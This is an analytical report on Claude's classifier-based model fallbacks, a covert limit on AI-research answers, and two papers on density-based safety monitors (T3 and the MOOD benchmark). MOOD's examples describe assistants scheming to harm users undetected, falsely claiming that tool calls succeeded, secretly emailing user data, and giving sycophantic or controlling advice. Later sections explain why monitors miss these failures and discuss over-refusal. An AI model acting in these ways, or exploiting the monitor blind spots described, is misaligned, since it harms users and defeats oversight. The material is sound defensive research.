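The overall score hardly changed, but the GPQA Diamond scores differ by about 38 points, so Opus 4.8 had supplied roughly 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. The high combined score shows that Opus 4.8 handled most of the questions switched to it well. A student asking those questions would have lost little from the switch, while a professional biologist who needed abilities that only Fable 5 had would have lost much more.

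### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. When the system detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

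The reaction was far larger than one would expect from that share. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but "intellectually consistent", and sees the hidden one as the damaging part. Because of the hidden filter, anyone working on AI who got a poor answer had to wonder whether the model could have done better.

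By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, Goldman reports. A visible switch lets users report those mistakes. When the limit is hidden, a person whose harmless request triggers it gets a bad answer and has nothing specific to report, so the developer learns less about false positives.

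### Fewer switches after August

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Staff had rewritten the rules for which requests it should flag, consulted experts and produced new training data. Anthropic said in its August announcement that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

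A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% figure more narrowly, as the reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine rather than in all biology fallbacks. Neither description gives the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, though Anthropic reports checking that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and dangerous applications).

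Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Fewer switches can therefore mean that the classifier has become more accurate, that the company now permits more, or both.

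### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The table shows where most Claude applications send flagged requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
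| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 handles biology requests itself because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research tasks that worry the company most. However, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 with its fallback. A fallback of this kind has to lack one dangerous ability, but it can match the original model at almost everything else.

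Opus 5.5, released in September, was capable enough to need the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds that the company had temporarily widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers while it worked to reduce false positives. Opus 5.5 also hands a narrow set of requests about developing frontier language models to Opus 5, and this time the user can see the switch. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback to another model.

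### What users learn about a switch

When Claude switches models, it shows a notice about the change and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user selects the original again, according to Anthropic's help page. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. OpenAI's safety routing, as Turley described it in 2025, returned to the original model automatically, and ChatGPT named the active model only when asked.

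Claude's notices of a switch are less dependable outside Anthropic's own apps. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), developers who use the model through its programming interface get a refusal instead of a switch unless they have set up a fallback for each request. If they have, the response records which model answered, but the app's users see this only if the app displays it.

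The two notices also serve different needs. A programmer whose request has gone to Opus 4.8 needs to know that a better answer may exist. If OpenAI is right, a person in distress whose message has gone to a reasoning model is already getting the better answer, so telling them about the switch is mainly useful for explaining why the conversation has changed and respecting their choice of model.

### Who bears the cost of false alarms

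When OpenAI's safety routing raises a false alarm, the user waits longer and may lose the tone they are used to, and OpenAI uses extra computation to run a reasoning model. A false alarm with Claude gives a harmless user a less capable model for the subject they asked about. Security professionals and biologists are affected most. They can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for looser safeguards, but they have to prove that their purposes are legitimate.

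Anthropic also charges some users for blocked requests. At launch, it did not charge for the input to a request that its classifiers blocked before any output, as Bricken and colleagues explain. By October, it charged for such requests if the biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers had blocked them. Blocked cybersecurity requests remained free. According to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and the company applies it where its false positive rates are lowest. If the biology classifier blocks a biologist's harmless request, the biologist can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching.

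OpenAI also has safeguards against dangerous capabilities, which are more comparable to Claude's. According to its October 2026 help page, GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity or subject them to additional checks, which occasionally affects legitimate work. If the system refuses a harmless user's request, that user gets no answer, whereas a Claude user usually gets one from Opus.

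### What outsiders can check

Because Claude records each switch, Vals AI could separate Fable 5's answers from those of Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that testers had to search for the record, however, because Claude Code put it in a separate log and not in the answer. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score from June is a poor guide to the system in November. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their data for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions.

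The GPT-5 router was harder for outsiders to test. OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning models, so benchmarks run that way bypassed the router. To study the router's decisions, a tester had to use ChatGPT itself and work out which model had replied. Testing the safety routing realistically also requires messages from people in distress, or convincing imitations of such messages.

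In both ChatGPT and Claude, missed switches are harder to count than unnecessary ones. A user with a harmless request can complain about a switch, but someone who gets dangerous help from Fable 5 will not report it, and a person whose distress ChatGPT fails to detect may not know that a different model was available. The best public evidence on Claude's misses comes from people Anthropic invited to attack the classifiers. Anthropic says that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

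## The Trust the Typical filter, which flags prompts unlike ordinary ones

The classifiers that guard Claude learn from examples of requests they should flag, so they may miss an attack unlike any of those examples. Developers build a density-based monitor by fitting a statistical model to ordinary inputs alone. The monitor then flags any input that the model assigns a low probability.

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present T3, a filter for language model prompts that learns only from safe prompts and flags those unlike them. They reason that jailbreaks and toxic messages must differ from ordinary usage, so a filter that recognises ordinary prompts should catch even new kinds of attack. But it could also flag harmless prompts that are unusual, and miss harmful requests worded like ordinary instructions.

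### Three measures of how unusual a text is

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T),

where each p is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

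Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations instead. Each text becomes a list of numbers, often the average of the activations for its tokens, and the distance measures how far that list is from the average list for ordinary texts. It also takes into account how ordinary texts vary. If z is the new list, μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together, the squared distance is

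D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose each text has only two numbers, a and b. Across ordinary texts, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. The formula then becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

The point (2, 2) is 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance, and its D² is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. The point (1, −1) is only 1.4 units from the mean, but its D² is 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 because it does not follow the pattern that links the two numbers. If ordinary texts follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 12% of them are at least as unusual as the first point, but only one in 22,000 is as unusual as the second.

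A nearest-neighbour measure does not assume that ordinary texts follow a bell curve. The monitor keeps a collection of ordinary texts and measures the distance from a new text to, say, the fifth closest. If the ordinary texts formed a ring, a new text at the centre would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero because it lies at their mean, but the monitor would flag it under the nearest-neighbour measure because even its closest neighbours would be far away.

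Averaging the activations of a text's tokens can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Ordinary texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unusual texts have one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds average about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

### When unfamiliar data look more probable

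The idea of refusing low-probability inputs dates back to at least 1994, but a 2018 experiment with images made researchers wary of it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher probability than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the animals and vehicles 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A monitor that flagged improbable images would have flagged the animals and vehicles and passed the house numbers.

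The result held for three types of generative model and several pairs of image collections, but it did not hold in reverse. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to images of animals and vehicles than to images of house numbers.

One proposed explanation is that the most probable outcomes can be ones that hardly ever occur. Imagine tossing a coin 1,000 times when it has a 60% chance of landing heads. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Almost every real sequence has about 600 heads. Each of these sequences is less probable than 1,000 heads, but there are vastly more of them. They make up what information theorists call the typical set, the outcomes for which −log p(x) is close to its average value H:

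|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs outside this set, including those that are too probable. Their test caught several of the earlier failures, but its success on the same pair of image collections varied drastically from one generative model to another.

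Another remedy compares two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a study from 2019, subtracts the log probability under a background model from the log probability under the main one:

score = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

The background model p₀ learns from randomly altered copies of the ordinary data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that both models should capture background features about equally well, so those features cancel and the score reflects the remaining features. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that, on DNA sequences, the score depended much less on the sequence's chemical make-up and reached an AUROC of 0.755.

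Text generators can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Using the perplexity of its summaries to detect the unfamiliar articles gave an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that a model can be very sure of whatever the article is about.

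The Mahalanobis distance of the same summaries had an AUROC of 0.944, but that of the articles themselves had only 0.651. Ren and colleagues raised the article score to 0.828 by subtracting a second distance, between the article and general web text, which is the same idea as the likelihood ratio. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison, perplexity again did worse than chance. Their own method, which learns which tokens to emphasise instead of averaging them equally, had an AUROC of 0.975 on the articles.

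### A density model cannot tell what it should look for

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better density models will not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from a foreign source are proportional to

p(x | foreign) / p(x | ordinary).

A density-based monitor estimates only the denominator of this ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A monitor with a perfect model of the ordinary inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.92 because very low values are almost never foreign, but choosing that rule requires knowing something about the foreign inputs.

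They found the same conflict in an experiment with photographs. As they made their model of the ordinary images less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting foreign ones. They also object to typicality as a remedy, because it can be defined in several ways and the choice between them can be arbitrary.

Distances between activations can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

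A safety filter has to do more than any of these detectors, because a prompt can come from an unfamiliar source and still be harmless.

### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 adapts a method that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for images. T3's examples of ordinary prompts are about 40,000 safe prompts from datasets that developers use to train chatbots to follow instructions, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three models called encoders each convert every prompt into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

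For each encoder, T3 compares a batch of new prompts with a reference set of safe ones. It draws a ball around every reference prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and a ball around every new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. It then computes four features for each new prompt:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any reference prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
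- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's own ball. (It is unrelated to recall as the share of problems a detector flags.)
- Coverage is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

T3 describes each prompt with 12 numbers, four features from each of three encoders. Ganguly and colleagues split the safe prompts into two halves, computed the features of one half against the other, and fitted a density model to them. They tried both a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell curves, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ordinary data. T3 flags a prompt if its 12 numbers are unusual for a safe prompt. In principle, it can flag a prompt for being too close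 to the reference prompts as well as too far from them, as a typicality test would.

Suppose prompts are points on a line and k = 1. The reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the ball around each has a radius of 1. The batch contains ordinary prompts at 1.4 and 2.6 and a strange one at 9.

| New prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
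| At 9, with another strange prompt at 9.2 in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At 9, with no other strange prompt in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With a neighbour at 9.2, the strange prompt has a tiny ball that contains no reference prompts. Without that neighbour, its ball extends down to 2.6 and includes the reference prompt at 3, so two of its four features look much more ordinary even though the prompt has not changed.

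T3's accuracy depends heavily on two features, recall and coverage. On four test sets, T3 had error rates of 0.1% to 4% using only these two, compared with 21% to 35% using only precision and density. In a benchmark with thousands of similar offensive messages, each message has close neighbours, whereas a chatbot might receive a single attack among ordinary requests.

Batch size also matters. Ganguly and colleagues prove that an ordinary prompt's average recall is k divided by the number of prompts in the batch. With k = 5, that is about 16% in a batch of 32 and 0.05% in a batch of 10,000. A density model fitted to large batches could therefore misjudge ordinary prompts in small ones. The researchers ran T3 on small batches inside vLLM, a program for running language models, but measured only speed. Checking the output every 20 words slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%.

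### What the 2.0% error rate measures

The paper's most striking result is a false positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. It compares this with 75.2% for the "best baseline", DuoGuard, which is a guard model (a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether text is safe). But the same table lists 53.2% for another guard model, PolyGuard, and 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. T3's lead over its best competitor is therefore about 50 percentage points instead of 73.

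Ganguly and colleagues define the rate as the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. However, the rates they published are probably the share of harmful prompts that the filter misses when it flags 5% of the safe ones, a measure that Li and colleagues call by the same name. One experiment, with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe test prompts, has a rate of 4.35%, which equals 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, the rate of 22.17% equals 133 out of 600.

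On this reading, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts and flagged 5% of the safe prompts, which is still an excellent result on the benchmark. But at those rates, if one in 1,000 prompts sent to a chatbot were harmful, only one flag in 52 would be correct.

The comparison also disadvantages guard models that output only "safe" or "unsafe", because without a finer score there may be no threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts. This probably explains why the ordinary version of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, has an error rate of 100% on all the toxicity tests. When the researchers used its underlying probabilities instead, its error rate on OffensEval fell to 70%.

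### Harm or genre

T3's safe prompts are mostly instructions and questions to a chatbot, while several of the harmful collections consist of social media posts. A filter could recognize the posts by their hashtags, slang and lack of any request, without detecting harm. AUROC cannot reveal this confounding by data source when every harmful example comes from one source and every safe example from another.

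In one experiment, the researchers used mathematics problems as the ordinary data and texts about philosophy, literature or cooking as the unusual data. Nearly all the methods separated the two extremely well, including simple ones that failed at detecting harm. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but a text can be unusual without being harmful.

If genre explains part of T3's success, the filter should do worse on harmful requests that look like ordinary instructions. This table gives AUROCs for the better of T3's two versions and for the best guard model or moderation service on each collection:

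| Harmful collection | Form | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Social media posts | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Davidson | Social media posts | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AdvBench | Requests | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | Requests | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | Requests | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails | Requests | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Requests | 0.68 | 0.84 |

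T3 beats its competitors on the posts but loses on four of the six collections of requests. AdvBench is the clear exception. If its requests closely resemble one another, the balls around them would be very small, which would lower their recall and coverage and make them easy to flag.

The same pattern is stronger with the simpler measures. Plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six toxicity collections, but only 0.22 to 0.27 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. By that measure, the harmful requests in these four collections tended to be closer to the average safe prompt than other safe prompts were. This is a text counterpart to the house-number result.

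### Experiments that control for the source

The best evidence that T3 detects more than genre comes from OR-Bench, a collection built to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both the safe and the toxic prompts came from OR-Bench, and T3 separated them with an AUROC of 0.93, about the same as DuoGuard. The two sets might still differ in style, but much less than tweets differ from instructions.

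The test is weaker evidence about over-refusal itself, because Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The filter had therefore already learned what harmless but alarming requests look like, and one fitted to everyday instructions might flag many of them. Ganguly and colleagues also claim a 75% reduction in over-refusals compared with traditional methods. If their error rates are shares of missed harmful prompts, every method in the comparison refused the same 5% of safe prompts, and any advantage T3 had was in missing fewer toxic ones. It missed 22%, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard.

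An experiment with Anthropic's hh-rlhf data controlled for the source even more tightly. People had compared pairs of chatbot responses, and the researchers treated the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Every method scored close to chance. This is weak evidence against T3, because the two responses often differ by only a few words and the preferred one may contain profanity. However, an appendix lists the same data among the sources of T3's safe prompts, which conflicts with the claim that those prompts included nothing toxic.

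Ganguly and colleagues give most weight to a test with HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed two of the 46 prompts. But HILL produced all 46, so they may share a recognisable style. The safe prompts came from Dolly and included no harmless questions in that style, so the test doesn't show whether T3 detects the harm or only the style. If it detects only the style, it would also flag a real chemistry student who phrases questions the same way.

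WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so a test on it could have answered this question, but Trust the Typical took its safe examples from its usual instruction data instead. It also counted every prompt written in the style of an attack as harmful, whatever its harm label. Under that rule, a filter gets credit for detecting the style, while a guard model that correctly passes a harmless prompt in the same style is marked wrong. T3 had the highest AUROC on the human-labelled part, 0.89, but missed 37% of the prompts it was supposed to catch.

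The results in other languages have the same limitation. On one set of toxic prompts, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts share the same geometric pattern in every language. But they describe T3's safe data as English, and a filter that flagged every Japanese prompt would also separate toxic Japanese from safe English very well. Unfamiliar language cannot be the whole explanation, because the English result was just as high. Still, to show that T3 works in Japanese, the researchers would need to show that it passes harmless Japanese prompts. Its near-perfect scores on harmful requests about programming and human resources need the same check with harmless requests on those subjects.

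T3's results also depend on the encoder. The version that had missed 2% of the offensive posts in OffensEval missed 40% with a larger encoder of 8 billion parameters. Ganguly and colleagues present this experiment as proof that T3's advantage over other density-based methods does not come from its encoders, and T3 did still outperform them. But if harmful text had strong and consistent geometric differences from ordinary text, T3 should not miss so much more of it with a larger encoder.

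### A test with harmless posts

The two explanations make different predictions about four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | If T3 detects harm | If T3 detects genre |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instruction | Pass | Pass |
| Offensive post | Flag | Flag |
| Harmless post | Pass | Flag |
| Harmful instruction | Flag | Pass |

T3's best results are in the first two rows, which cannot separate the explanations. The results for harmful instructions are mixed, which suggests that T3 responds to both harm and genre. The paper has no results for harmless posts. OffensEval also contains posts that its annotators judged inoffensive, so researchers could easily run these through T3 with its threshold unchanged. If T3 flagged 98% of the offensive posts and 10% of the harmless ones, it would be detecting harm. If it flagged 95% of the harmless ones, the 2.0% error rate would mostly measure the difference between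 tweets and instructions.

If T3 failed that test, its developers could add harmless posts to the safe data and refit the filter. The OR-Bench result suggests the filter would keep some of its accuracy. But the developers would have to repeat this for every genre that users bring to a chatbot, which would give up part of the advantage of not having to collect examples of harm.

If T3 detects genre rather than harm, the effect on users depends on where flagged prompts go. The vLLM version stops the model's answer, so it would cut off a user who had pasted in a harmless tweet for translation. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a slower model that reasons about a user's intent in borderline cases. T3 is fast enough for a first check, taking 69 milliseconds for a batch of eight responses compared with 677 for Llama Guard. The slower model could let the harmless tweet through, but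 it would not receive a harmful instruction that T3 had scored as ordinary.

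## The MOOD test of density-based monitors on unfamiliar failures

T3 works alone, but a developer who already has a guard model could run a density-based monitor beside it to catch kinds of harm absent from the guard's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a monitor adds in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), covers lies, flattery and scheming by an AI assistant as well as jailbreaks.

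### Failures left out of training

Existing guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their training data probably cover most known failures. Researchers could search for new ones, but developers would probably add these to the next version's training data, and the test would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a set of conversations that left out several well-known failures.

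The training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to chatbots. A language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each response was.

The benchmark then tests seven kinds of failure. In four, the prompts differ from those in training. In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are unusual.

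| Failure | Unfamiliar part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | A user asks in a letter-substitution code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers |
| False claims about tools | Prompt | A command to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant reports that the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool calls | Prompt | A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone before answering |
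| Insecure code | Prompt | The assistant writes a database query that an attacker could hijack |
| Scheming | Response | The assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | The assistant lavishes praise on a user who asks about skipping a step in a car repair |
| Controlling advice | Response | The assistant subtly steers the user towards acts that will harm them |

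A language model checked samples of the training data for examples of the missing failures. For five of the seven failures, it found matches in less than 1.5% of the guard's training conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the checker's mistakes. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling advice. The guard also detected controlling advice best, so this failure may have been more familiar to it than the others.

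The general text used to train the underlying language models probably included material about jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because a guard learns which behaviour to flag mainly from its later safety training.

### Adding an unfamiliarity score to the guard's score

The researchers tested two density-based scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. For perplexity, they trained a language model on the safe conversations and used it to score both the user's and the assistant's messages in each new conversation. For Mahalanobis distance, they measured how far the guard model's activations at the last token were from its activations on the safe training conversations.

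They combined the scores with a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

If the weight λ is zero, the system's decision depends only on the guard. If λ is very large, the decision depends almost entirely on unfamiliarity, and the system misses familiar kinds of harmful conversations. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations. Tuning λ on the seven unfamiliar failures might have produced better results, but it would have defeated the purpose of the test, because a developer cannot tune a system on failures that nobody has foreseen.

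They set the threshold so that the system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The test set had 2,160 of these, so about 22 scored above the threshold.

A weighted sum can miss a very unusual conversation if the guard wrongly gives it a very low score. Suppose the distance has a weight λ of 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 90 gets a combined score of 8, so the system flags it. A lie about a playlist with the same distance but a guard score of −6 gets 3, so the system doesn't flag it.

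### Recall on the seven failures

The main results use guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations that each system flagged at the 1% false positive rate. The last row is recalculated from the rows above it.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
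| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

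The published averages include the familiar harmful conversations, on which every version of the guard does well. On the unfamiliar failures alone, adding both detectors raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger than the published one, but the monitor still misses about three in five unfamiliar failures.

Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks and scheming. No combination in the table caught even 10% of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools.

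Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest score from the group. The idea was that the guards' scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations, so at least one would be high enough to raise an alarm. The ensemble's published average was 37.1%, lower than a single guard's, because the five models' scores were highly correlated.

The size of the gain depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the guard alone averaged 33.7% and the version with both detectors 35.5%, a gain of only 1.8 points. The gain also depends on which activations the Mahalanobis detector uses. The guard's activations at the last token gave the 44.8% in the table, while five alternatives, such as averaging over all tokens, gave between 39.3% and 40.6%. The researchers chose λ without using the unfamiliar failures, but they compared the activations by recall on those same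 failures. If they used that comparison to choose the last-token activations, 44.8% is somewhat optimistic.

### Why the detectors missed lies about tools

Part of the problem with perplexity is that it averages over all the tokens in a conversation. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, and −log p is 1 for each ordinary token. Ten very strange tokens with a value of 6 raise the average from 1 to 1.125, which raises the perplexity from 2.7 to 3.1. If the conversation instead has 100 tokens of flattery with a value of only 2.5, the average rises to 1.375 and the perplexity to 4.0. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in individual conversations, where many tokens in a sycophantic reply had high perplexity but very few did in a conversation with a false claim about a tool.

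Better averaging might not be enough, because a lie can be an ordinary sentence for an assistant to write. "Your playlist has been created successfully" is a lie only because an error message came before it. Adding perplexity reduced recall on both kinds of deception about tools, which suggests that these conversations were easier to predict than many safe ones, possibly because function calls repeat names from earlier in the conversation.

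To study the Mahalanobis detector, the researchers plotted the activations of a larger guard, built on the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay along the same line, so they did not look unusual, even though the guard's training data had excluded them. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that its training did not require. A guard trained only to separate safe from unsafe may represent flattery and ordinary friendliness similarly.

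Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers. Even a detector they trained on activations from both ordinary and foreign photographs could not clearly separate the hardest foreign ones from the ordinary ones. They also limited Mahalanobis distance to the directions in activation space that best revealed a particular set of foreign images, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set could make detection worse on others, so a developer would have to foresee the next failure to choose the right directions.

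The Mahalanobis detector produced its largest relative gains in recall on insecure code and deception about tools, which lay far from the guard's decision boundary. These gains were small in absolute terms because recall started near zero. For the 32-billion-parameter guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%. One possible explanation is the weighted sum, in which a very safe score from the guard would outweigh a moderately high distance.

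### A larger guard or more varied training

With Qwen2.5, adding both detectors to the smallest guard helped slightly more than using a guard about 20 times larger. The published average for the guard alone rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion, while the smallest guard with both detectors reached 36.7%. The perplexity detector needs a second language model, but running two small models still takes much less compute than running the large one.

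However, the small guard with detectors caught more scheming conversations than the large guard alone (43% compared with 25%) but less controlling advice (74% compared with 86%).

Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue in larger models. Their Qwen2.5 results mostly support this, but their Gemma 2 results do not. The Gemma 2 guard's result with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones.

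More varied training data is another alternative, and commercial guards already learn from many more kinds of failure than the MOOD training set contains. To test it, the researchers trained guards on the original data plus the other six failures and measured recall on the one left out. Some failures resemble each other, so an improvement might come from one similar example set instead of from variety. They therefore also trained six guards, each with only one added failure, and counted how many conversations at least one of the six caught. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, in percent:

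| Failure left out | Original guard | At least one of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling advice | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
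| Average | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Varied training data helped detect scheming and hidden tool calls, where the guard trained on all the data far outperformed the six separate guards. It made little difference for other failures, and insecure code remained almost undetectable. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

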